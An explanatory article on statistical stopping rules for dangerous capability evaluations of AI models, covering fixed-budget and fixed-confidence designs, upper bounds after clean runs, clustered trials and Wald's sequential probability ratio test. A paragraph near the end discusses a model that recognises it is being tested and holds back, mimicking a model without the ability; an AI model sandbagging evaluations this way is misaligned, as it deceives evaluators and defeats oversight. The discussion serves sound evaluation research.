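# Fixed-budget and fixed-confidence stopping rules for dangerous capability evaluations

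## The two kinds of stopping rule and what each one fixes

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before a model is released. A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so the evaluator has to repeat the task and needs a stopping rule, set before testing begins, to determine when to stop. A fixed-budget rule ends testing after a preset number of runs, amount of compute or length of time, but leaves the probability of error to vary. A fixed-confidence rule ends testing when the evidence meets a preset target for error or precision, so the amount of testing isn't fixed in advance.

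### Trials and the decision that rests on them

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only if it weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does not provide the centrifuges needed to do it.

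In a cyber evaluation, a trial might begin with the evaluator starting the model on an isolated copy of a small network and telling it to retrieve a hidden file. The model works until it finds the file, gives up or runs out of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). A scoring program records success or failure, and the evaluator resets the network for the next trial. In AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), a trial is likewise a single run of the model, and the sample size is the number of tasks times the number of repetitions, so 40 tasks with five runs each make 200 trials. Other evaluations need a different unit. One participant is the natural trial in a study cited by CSIS, which found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

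The unit matters because the statistics assume independent trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the published documentation of Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and found four prompts that drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a rate per prompt, but users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

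Once the evaluator has stated the unit, the quantity of interest is the success rate, *p*, which is the probability that the model shows the capability in one trial under stated conditions. Those conditions include the prompts, the tools and the scoring rule. Changing any of them may change *p*, even if the model stays the same.

Developers use the results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note that these arguments often rest on the assumption that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. A developer who accepts this assumption may release the model after a clean result, or add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back if the capability appears. Barnett and Thiergart consider the assumption weak.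 A success proves that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator did not find the right prompt or tools. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and no stopping rule makes up for doing it badly, because even a thousand failures with a poor prompt may not show how the model would perform with a better one.

### Two errors and a running example

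One success shows that *p* is above zero, but the decision usually depends on how far above. Consider an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success. If *p* is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. So it makes sense for the evaluator to set a danger threshold and, for the decision at hand, treat the capability as present if *p* is at or above it.

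Suppose the danger threshold is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.1%. The evaluator can miss a danger by clearing a model whose success rate is 1% or more, or raise a false alarm by declaring the capability present when the rate is 0.1% or less. The evaluator might want to limit the probability of each error to 5%. If the true rate is between the two, such as 0.4%, neither answer counts as an error, and the design doesn't guarantee which one the test will give.

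These figures are illustrative, and there is a good argument against treating the two errors alike. Kaur derives how strong the evidence from a clean result must be from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one needlessly. If it is 100 times worse, release makes sense only when the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 100 or lower. In the example, suppose the model is equally likely to have a dangerous rate of 1% or an acceptable rate of 0.1%. A test with both errors at 5% clears the dangerous model 5% of the time and the acceptable one 95% of the time, so an all-clear lowers the odds of danger only to 1 to 19. To reach 1 to 100, the evaluator would have to push the probability of missing a dangerous model below 1%. Equal errors of 5% do keep the arithmetic simple and make different designs easy to compare.

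### Fixing the cost or fixing the error

Suppose there is money for 100 trials. The evaluator still has to choose how many successes will count as proof of danger, and changing that number to make one error less likely makes the other more likely. The table gives the exact probabilities for three fixed-budget plans.

| Trials | Declare the capability present at | Missed danger if *p* = 1% | False alarm if *p* = 0.1% |
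|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 or more successes | 36.6% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2 or more successes | 73.6% | 0.5% |
| 628 | 3 or more successes | 5.0% | 2.6% |

With 100 trials, no cutoff comes close to the target. The smallest fixed number of trials that holds both errors to 5% is 628. A fixed-budget design can therefore meet an error target if the evaluator names the two rates in advance and can run enough trials. But the number of trials doesn't change as results come in. If a model succeeds in each of its first five trials, the answer is no longer in doubt, but the evaluator must still run 623 more.

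A fixed-confidence design stops when the evidence is strong enough. It will need only a handful of trials for a model that succeeds half the time, while a model that never succeeds will need hundreds. As the statistician Peter Armitage explains in the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, the average length of the standard test normally peaks when the true success rate is somewhere between the two hypotheses, where the evidence drifts towards neither conclusion. The evaluator therefore cannot say beforehand how many trials the test will need.

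Let τ be the number of trials when testing ends and δ the tolerated probability of a wrong answer. A fixed-budget design sets τ = *t* and aims to minimize P(wrong answer). A fixed-confidence design requires P(wrong answer) ≤ δ in every case it covers and aims to minimize the expected number of trials, E[τ]. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, state both definitions in this form for choosing among several options.

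Fixed budgets are common. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) observes that evaluations of language models often test every item the same number of times, even after the estimates are precise. Habit may explain some of this, but there are also practical reasons. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), a study of US military testing, found that planners often write the number of test runs into official documents early on. It adds that stopping early is hard when scoring one run takes longer than the gap before the next. An AI evaluation whose transcripts need expert graders would have the same problem.

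### Three things called a budget

The word "budget" has at least three meanings in this field. The trial budget is the number of trials the evaluation may run. The attempt limit is the most tokens, turns or time the model may use within one trial. "Budget" can also mean the length of a whole red-teaming campaign (for example, six testers for two weeks), in which people or programs search for ways to make a model do harm.

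Confusing the number of trials with the limit on each attempt leads to misreadings. When AISI warns that "fixed-budget evaluations" can underestimate what recent models do as agents, it means that the model can run out of room to work within an attempt, however many trials are run. But both budgets draw on the same money. A billion tokens is enough for 1,000 trials of a million tokens each, or for ten trials of 100 million. Ten trials are very few for a threshold of 1%, since a model exactly at the threshold would fail all ten about 90% of the time. But the longer attempts may raise *p*, perhaps far above 1%.

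A confidence target usually governs only the trial budget. The evaluator stops when there have been enough trials to settle a question about *p*, which is the success rate at a particular attempt limit. Strong evidence that this rate is below 1% at a million tokens per attempt is no evidence about the rate at 100 million, unless the evaluator has a separate reason to think the extra tokens make no difference.

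Campaigns are harder to count as trials. If a tester sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because the probes are neither independent nor alike. A second trial requires running the whole procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. By this count, a two-week campaign that finds nothing is a single failure. Counting a hundred probes as separate trials would inflate the sample size a hundredfold, in the evaluator's favor.

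### Three things called confidence

"Stop when we are 95% confident" is an incomplete instruction, because it does not say confident of what.

A fixed-confidence rule may be used to decide between two hypotheses, as in the running example. Abraham Wald, the mathematician who founded the theory, described this aim in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945). The tester chooses two values of the unknown rate and the risk of error to tolerate at each, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between the hypotheses. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), similarly frame the claim that a capability is absent as a test of whether the success rate is below a stated threshold. They also report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too little statistical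 power for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

A fixed-confidence rule may also tell the evaluator to stop once the interval around the estimated rate is narrow enough, whatever the estimate is. That can be the wrong target for a release decision. Suppose the decision depends on whether the rate is above 1%. Ten successes in 20 trials give a 95% interval from about 27% to 73%, which is wide but entirely above the threshold. Ten successes in 1,000 trials give an interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which is much narrower but includes the threshold, so the evaluator still can't tell whether the rate is above it.

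An evaluation may also need to pick the best of several options, which statisticians call arms, such as five ways of prompting the model or a set of rival models. *Best Arm Identification* (Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric, 2012) illustrates the two designs with a company testing variants of a product. The company can enrol a fixed number of customers and make the best choice it can, or it can keep enrolling them until it is, say, 95% confident of having found the best variant. That confidence applies only to the ranking, so the best of five prompts may succeed 40% of the time or once in 10,000 attempts. Reaching it can also require needless testing, since distinguishing a prompt that works 40% of the time from one that works 41% takes a great many trials, and both are far over the threshold.

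With several arms, an evaluator on a fixed budget also has to choose which arm gets the next trial. This is why *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) relays a description of fixed confidence as a problem of when to stop and of fixed budget as a problem of how to allocate resources. An evaluator testing one model on one task with one prompt has nothing to allocate and chooses only the number of trials and the cutoff.

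### Where the two designs come from

Using early results to decide how much more to test predates Wald's work. In 1929 Harold Dodge and Harry Romig proposed inspecting a small sample from each batch of factory goods and drawing another only if the result was unclear. The general theory came out of wartime gunnery. Wojton and colleagues recount that Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was interested in the probability that anti-aircraft fire would hit a dive bomber heading straight for the gun. He wanted a rule, set in advance, for ending the firing trials early.

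His question reached the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, where its director, W. Allen Wallis, worked on it with the economist Milton Friedman. They decided that the mathematics might be beyond them and took the problem to Wald. In a memoir quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wallis recalls that Wald was unenthusiastic when they met, but phoned the next day to say that such tests might exist, though they would probably be less powerful than the usual ones. The day after that, Wald phoned again to say that the tests did exist and were more powerful, and that he could tell them how to make them. His method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares the two hypotheses after every observation. The American authorities thought it useful enough to keep from the enemy for a time, and Wald published the theory in *Sequential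 Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

The names "fixed budget" and "fixed confidence" come from later research on multi-armed bandits, a mathematical model named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The problem of finding the best machine had been studied since the 1950s as ranking and identification. Kaufmann and colleagues connect the bandit problems to statistical testing. When two machines are sampled equally often, the fixed-budget problem becomes an ordinary test with a set sample size, and the fixed-confidence problem becomes a sequential test like Wald's. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) use both terms in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of ways to shorten language-model benchmarks, and point out that a fixed-budget method redistributes the budget without reducing it. Methods that stop early can reduce it, but they may need almost the full benchmark when two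 models are nearly equal.

### Adding a cap

No evaluator has unlimited time, so in practice a fixed-confidence design usually needs a maximum number of trials. The idea dates back to Wald, who suggested cutting off very long tests and taking whichever decision looked most appropriate at that point. Under a US military handbook cited by Wojton and colleagues, planners should schedule sequential tests by the longest time allowed, not by the expected stopping point, so that an unlucky run does not overshoot the schedule. Gabillon and colleagues report that, in bandit research, Oded Maron and Andrew Moore fixed both a confidence level and a maximum number of rounds.

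The test may reach the cap without an answer. Forcing a decision at that point changes the error probabilities, as Armitage warns, unless the cap is very high. An evaluator who wants to keep both error probabilities at 5% can instead report the result as undecided, but someone must decide beforehand whether an undecided result delays the release.

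## What a fixed number of trials can show when the capability never appears

Many fixed-budget evaluations end without a single success. Developers hope for this result, but a dangerous model can also produce it by luck. How often that happens depends on the number of trials.

### From a clean run to an upper bound

If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent trials all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a model exactly at a danger threshold of 1%, this probability first drops below 5% at 299 trials. For a threshold of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 trials. A model above the threshold is even less likely to fail every trial, so an evaluator who clears a model only if it fails all of them has a less than 5% chance of clearing a model that is at or above the threshold.

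This plan needs fewer trials because it does not limit false alarms. A model with an acceptable rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials, and the evaluator would then hold it back. Controlling both errors in the running example took 628 trials and a rule that tolerated two successes.

Solving the same formula for the rate gives an upper bound. Let *U* be the rate at which a clean run would have probability α. Then (1 − *U*)^*n* = α, so *U* = 1 − α^(1/*n*). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the bound this way for small medical trials and use it to choose the sample size. For example, up to 31% of patients given a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence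 that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and its natural logarithm is almost exactly −3, so the bound *U* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials in which the capability never appears, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. After ten such trials, the exact bound is 26% and the rule gives 30%.

The exact bound is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from binomial probabilities and handles any number of successes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) explains that this interval is guaranteed to cover the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, but tends to be wider than necessary. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, is useless here because the estimated standard error is zero when there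 are no successes. The interval then shrinks to the single point 0%, however many trials the evaluator ran. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns more generally that intervals of this type misstate the uncertainty in small evaluations of language models.

The 95% describes how the method performs over many evaluations, and it requires a sample size chosen before the results come in. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same bound to false alerts from a detector of AI-written text, points out that the 95% is not a probability for the rate itself. Suppose an evaluator starts with nine-to-one odds that a model's rate is 1% rather than 0.1%. After 299 clean trials, the evaluator should still put the probability of the dangerous 1% rate at 38%. An evaluator who started with even odds should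 put it at 6%.

### How far a clean run should shift the odds

Those two figures come from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For a clean run, Kaur writes it as [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]^*n*, where *p*₁ is the dangerous rate and *p*₀ the acceptable one. The evaluator multiplies the prior odds of danger by this ratio. With rates of 1% and 0.1%, 299 clean trials give a ratio of 0.067, which cuts the odds fifteenfold. A hundred clean trials give 0.40, which cuts them only by a factor of about 2.5.

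Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the dangerous one, because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. The closer the two rates are, the more trials it takes to tell them apart. If the dangerous rate is 1%, cutting the odds that the true rate is the dangerous one tenfold takes 458 clean trials when the acceptable rate is 0.5% and 255 when it is 0.1%. The table gives Kaur's requirements.

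| What the clean run should achieve | Dangerous rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Hold missed danger below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the rate, so when the rate is low enough, it exceeds any budget. Kaur's two theorems locate this boundary. Let *N* be the largest number of independent trials anyone could run, *F* the factor by which the odds should fall, and *r* the ratio of the acceptable rate to the dangerous one. The boundary is a dangerous rate of about ln *F* / [*N*(1 − *r*)]. Above it, the first theorem guarantees that some clean run of at most *N* trials will provide the evidence. Below it, the second theorem shows that no such run can, however varied the prompts.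 With 100,000 trials, a ratio of one half and the aim of halving the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular chemical or biological risk lies below that, since the true rates are largely unmeasured.

A ceiling of 100,000 trials is reasonable for short prompts but far too high for agents that work for hours on each trial. If an evaluator can run at most 1,000 trials, the boundary rises to about 0.14% for halving the odds and 0.46% for cutting them tenfold. The second theorem then applies to rates that an attacker could exploit with a few hundred attempts.

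Both theorems hold for a fixed scoring rule, but an evaluator can sometimes learn more by changing the rule. In a cyber evaluation, a scorer might count any foothold on the network instead of requiring the model to reach the hidden file. Footholds are more common, so their absence is more informative, but the evaluator then needs a separate argument connecting footholds to reaching the file. Kaur's bound is also less restrictive for red-teaming procedures that are good at telling dangerous models from acceptable ones.

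### When one trial succeeds

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run with exactly one success. With 520 trials, a dangerous rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, a clean run lowers the odds of danger by a factor of 1.3 and a single success raises them by a factor of 1.5, so the success is stronger evidence. If the acceptable rate stays at half the dangerous rate, the two are equally strong at a dangerous rate of about 0.13%. Above that rate the clean run is stronger, and at 1% it provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale.

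Kaur uses this result against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The result is correct but easy to misread, because when the dangerous rate is 1%, zero successes and one success both favor safety. In 520 trials, a model with a rate of 1% should succeed about five times, and one with a rate of 0.5% between two and three times. A single success therefore favors the lower rate, cutting the odds of danger nearly sevenfold. If the safe rate is half the dangerous rate, one success is evidence of danger only when the dangerous rate is below about 0.27%.

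The comparison tests which of two success rates is more likely. One success that the evaluator can reproduce shows that the model can do the task at all, but no number of failed trials can show that it can't.

### Bounding one model and comparing two

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of giving none during the test. None has the 2,995 prompts needed to achieve the same for a rate of 0.1%. A model with that lower rate would get through the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited set of adversarial prompts, without a harmful answer 59% of the time, and through the 313 prompts of another suite, StrongREJECT, 73% of the time.

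The audit measures what suites of this size could show at assumed harm rates. It does not rank the suites by quality, and they don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses too readily, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur includes them because developers cite them all to support the same kind of release decision.

The suites do worse at comparing models. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) notes that researchers often call a study underpowered if this probability is below 80%. If a new model halved the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, AdvBench would detect the improvement 23% of the time and SafetyBench, the largest suite, 59% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts for each model.

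Part of the gap between 299 and 3,679 arises because the smaller number provides a weaker guarantee. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would complete 299 trials without a success only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that this model's rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs nearly 2,000 trials and a rule that allows up to 12 successes.

The rest comes from the second model. The 1% threshold is known exactly, but the older model's rate is an estimate with its own random error. With 520 prompts each, the two models should give about 5.2 and 2.6 harmful answers. The difference of 2.6 is smaller than its standard deviation of 2.8, so chance could easily hide or reverse it. With 3,679 prompts each, the expected difference is 18 and its standard deviation is about 7.

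### Related prompts carry less information

All these figures assume independent trials, but evaluators often run each task several times or write many prompts from one template. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so the tenth run adds less evidence than the first.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each group, or cluster, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same cluster. A correlation of 0 means two runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and a correlation of 1 means every run of a task has the same result. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect.

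Suppose an evaluator runs 30 hacking tasks ten times each, for 300 trials, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. With 158 trials, the clean-run formula gives a 20% probability of missed danger at a true success rate of 1%, compared with 4.9% for 300 independent trials. Kaur cautions that this shortcut is a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which every task has its own success rate. For the same 30 tasks, that model gives a 12% probability of missed danger and raises the upper bound on the success rate from 1.0% to 1.4%. Under this model, the evaluator would need 43 tasks with ten runs each to bring the probability of missed danger back below 5%.

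Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), language models answered each of 120 prompts 20 times, and a correlation of 0.258 reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 responses to 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions per underlying rule and a correlation near 0.9, for a design effect of about 40. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of harmful behavior in language models, treating every row of data as independent would have overstated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

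Repeating the same task provides only limited evidence. A formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that a cluster of observations with correlation ρ is never worth more than 1/ρ independent observations. If trials of the same task have a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand of them are worth at most ten independent trials. Money is usually better spent on new tasks.

The correction matters when the tasks represent a wider class, such as "intrusions into small networks". If the claim is only about the average success rate on those 30 tasks, and the evaluator resets everything between runs, the simple bound is valid without the correction.

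### Published claims of absence

Developers rarely publish enough data for these calculations. In nine disclosure documents for leading models, Kaur found just one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none with the information needed to correct for related prompts.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied a test of absence to published evaluations. The test's starting assumption is that the success rate is at or above the threshold, and the evaluator can claim absence only if the data reject that assumption. An underpowered evaluation has little chance of rejecting it even if the model lacks the capability. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% error limit, an evaluation of 298 trials has no chance, because even zero successes would fall just short of rejecting the assumption. The widely cited evaluations that they found underpowered were too small to establish absence,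 though the models may still have lacked the capabilities. They also derive a sequential version of the test that needs fewer trials on average.

Testing more capabilities raises the chance that at least one will look absent by luck. If a model is exactly at the 1% threshold on 20 separate capabilities and the evaluator runs 299 trials on each, that chance is 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities, which here raises the requirement from 299 clean trials to 597 for each. A developer who will release the model only if all 20 runs are clean does not need the correction, because a model with a dangerous capability would be released only if that capability never appeared in its own trials.

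The list of capabilities also has to be finite. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study the highest rate among categories that have never appeared in a sample. For *M* known categories and *n* trials, ln(*M*/α)/*n* is a valid upper bound at confidence level 1 − α. If the list is open-ended, they prove that no useful bound can depend on the number of trials alone. Testing for 20 named capabilities and finding none therefore puts no limit on the rate of an untested one.

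### Can absence ever be shown?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on what a model can do. If they are right, it may seem odd to calculate upper bounds.

Zero successes never prove a rate of zero, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. In most of the settings they tested, ordinary sampling found no harmful output, yet they proved that its probability was above zero, and in some cases above one in a million. The two findings are compatible because the samples were small, and the upper bounds from sampling alone ran from about 4% to 28%. Deciding whether to release a model requires knowing whether the rate is below a threshold, which can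 be well above one in a million. Regulators likewise expect drug companies to apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

The possibility that the test could not have found the capability is harder to rule out. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thorough their detection methods were whenever a study reports zero events. The clean-run formula accounts only for the number of observations. To check the detection method, Kaur recommends a positive control, running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. If that model also produces a clean run, the new model's clean run is very weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

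Even a positive control doesn't help if the new model recognizes the test and holds back while the reference model does not. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a sufficiently perceptive model can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability, so a safety case based on behavior alone has to assume that the model is cooperating. This objection defeats a claim about capability, no matter how many trials are run. The bound on *p* still holds because it describes what the model does under test conditions, whatever the reason.

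After 299 independent trials with no successes, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1% with these prompts, tools, attempt limit and scoring rule. Extending the claim to other tasks requires evidence that the tested ones are representative. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another of the eight suites, resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

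The further claim that the model is *unable* to cause the harm requires a margin of safety. *Safety Cases* (2024) advises developers to demonstrate a large one, because people may find ways to make a model more capable after release. If the model failed every trial on tasks much easier than the dangerous one, that would provide some margin.

If 520 trials produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.57%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 10%, the evaluator would need 2,844 trials with no successes.

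## Testing until the evidence favours one answer

The 299-trial plan is short but allows no successes, while the plan that allows two takes 628 trials, however the early ones go. Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) allows occasional successes but requires extra trials to offset them. After every trial, the evaluator checks whether the results so far favor one answer strongly enough to stop.

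### Keeping score

The test needs two specific rates to compare, which in the running example are the acceptable rate of 0.1% and the dangerous rate of 1%. The score starts at zero. After each trial, the evaluator divides the probability of that outcome at the 1% rate by its probability at the 0.1% rate, and adds the natural logarithm of the result to the score.

- A success adds ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303.
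- A failure adds ln(0.99/0.999) = −0.00905.

The running total is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio used for clean runs. A total of 2.303 means the results are ten times as probable at the dangerous rate as at the acceptable one. The evaluator keeps testing until the total reaches one of two boundaries, declaring the capability present at the upper one and clearing the model at the lower one.

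The boundaries come from the two error rates, α for a false alarm and β for a missed danger. If the evaluator declares danger only when the likelihood ratio is at least *A*, every sequence of results that leads to that verdict is at least *A* times as probable if the true rate is 1% as if it is 0.1%. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences gives 1 − β ≥ *A*α, or *A* ≤ (1 − β)/α. Wald treated the inequality as an equality and set the upper boundary at (1 − β)/α. By the same argument, the lower boundary is β/(1 − α). With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19, or plus and minus 2.944 on the natural logarithmic scale.

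Bayesian reasoning also leads to this rule. Pilditch describes stopping rules that end testing when the probability of a hypothesis, given the data, crosses a set level. An evaluator who starts with even odds between the two rates and stops when either reaches 95% probability will stop at the same boundaries, since 95 to 5 is 19 to 1.

If the model fails every trial, the score reaches −2.944 at trial 326 and the model is cleared. Each success raises the score by 2.303, which takes about 254 further failures to cancel. A model with one success is therefore cleared at trial 581, with two at trial 837 and with three at trial 1,092, provided the score hasn't already crossed the upper boundary of 2.944. One success is never enough to cross that boundary, even on the first trial. Crossing it takes two successes within the first 185 trials, three within 440 or four within 696.

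Clearing a model that never succeeds takes 326 trials, 27 more than the 299 needed under the plan that allows no successes. The extra trials offset the added risk of clearing a model after it has succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 3.8% chance of failing all 326 trials, and about a 1.3% chance of succeeding at least once but still being cleared.

### The average number of trials

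Wald also approximated the average length of the test by dividing the average final score by the average change per trial. At a true rate of 1%, if the test ends exactly on a boundary and is right 95% of the time, the average final score is 0.95 × 2.944 − 0.05 × 2.944 = 2.65. The average change per trial is 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.0141, which gives about 188 trials. The same calculation at a true rate of 0.1% gives about 393 trials.

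Both figures are too low because the score rarely ends exactly on the upper boundary. Each failure lowers the score slightly, but a success can raise it well past 2.944. Statisticians call this excess the "overshoot". In 1970, Gary Lorden proved a general upper limit on the average overshoot, which *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of his work, explains. In this example the limit is 3.77, which doesn't help because the overshoot can't exceed the 2.303 that a single success adds.

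Exact answers are easy to compute for trials that either succeed or fail, because the state of the test depends only on the number of trials and successes so far. *Design and performance evaluation in Kiefer-Weiss problems* (Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2022) gives a method that starts at a distant final trial and works backwards. At each state where testing continues, the expected number of remaining trials is one plus the average over the two possible next states. For the running example, this kind of calculation gives averages of 415 trials at the acceptable rate and 247 at the dangerous one.

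At the dangerous rate, runs that end in a declaration of danger finish with an average score of about 3.8 instead of 2.944. This extra evidence requires more trials, but it also reduces the false alarm rate to 2.3%, below the planned 5%. The probability of missed danger is 5.1%, slightly over the target.

Those error rates happen to be close to the 5.0% and 2.6% of the fixed design with 628 trials, so it is fair to compare how many trials the two designs need. On average, the SPRT uses 34% fewer trials than the fixed design when the true rate is the acceptable one, and 61% fewer when it is the dangerous one.

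| True success rate | Average trials | Declared dangerous | Still undecided after 628 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 415 | 2.3% | 7% |
| 0.4% | 530 | 46% | 25% |
| 1% | 247 | 94.9% | 6% |
| 10% | 20 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Some of the saving at the dangerous rate does not require Wald's theory. Under the 628-trial plan, a third success decides the result, so an evaluator could stop there without changing either error rate. Doing so cuts the average to about 294 trials for a model at 1%, not far above the SPRT's 247. But for a model at 0.1% the average is still 624, because the evaluator must run almost every trial to rule out a third success. The SPRT's main advantage over this shortcut is that it clears acceptable models sooner.

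### Making the error limits hold

Missing the 5% target by a tenth of a point is a small fault here, but Wald's boundaries don't guarantee that the miss will always be this small. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) state in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that, with these boundaries, the two error rates cannot add up to more than α + β, and each can exceed its target only slightly. With both targets at 5%, neither error rate can be more than 5.3%.

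An evaluator who needs a strict limit can instead use boundaries of 1/α and β, here 20 and 1/20. Fischer and Ramdas call this the conservative version. In the running example, it extends a clean run from 326 trials to 332, adds about eight trials to the average for an acceptable model, and lowers the chance of missing a dangerous model to just under 5%. The extra trials seem worthwhile for a safety test.

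They also developed a way to use the evidence that is otherwise wasted when the likelihood ratio overshoots the boundary. Before each trial, they multiply the coming change in the ratio by the largest factor that keeps the error guarantee when any excess over the boundary is discarded. The resulting test never takes longer than the conservative version. In their simulations with normally distributed data, it also needed fewer observations than Wald's original test, while guaranteeing both error limits. The gain may be smaller for success-or-failure trials, because their likelihood ratio moves in fixed jumps, which can leave some of the permitted error unused.

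A real model's rate will almost never equal either of the two rates in the test. Fischer and Ramdas prove that their test's false-alarm limit holds for every rate at or below the acceptable one, and its missed-danger limit for every rate at or above the dangerous one. Their proof requires that more successes always favour the higher rate, which is true of independent success-or-failure trials.

The two error targets can also differ. If releasing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying an acceptable one, the evaluator can reduce the missed-danger target to 1% and leave the false-alarm target at 5%. The lower boundary then moves to ln(0.01/0.95) = −4.554, and a clean run takes 504 trials to reach it.

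### In what sense the test is the best possible

Wald suspected that no other test could do better on average, and Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Any test, sequential or fixed-sample, whose two error probabilities are no larger than an SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average under both hypotheses. Within those error limits, no stopping rule can lower the average under one hypothesis, even by accepting a higher average under the other.

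The theorem compares tests by their actual error rates. The SPRT in the running example is optimal among tests with at most 5.1% missed danger and 2.3% false alarms. It isn't optimal for an evaluator who would accept 5% false alarms, because it uses extra trials to push the rate below that. Calculating the exact error rates and then adjusting the boundaries can save some of those trials.

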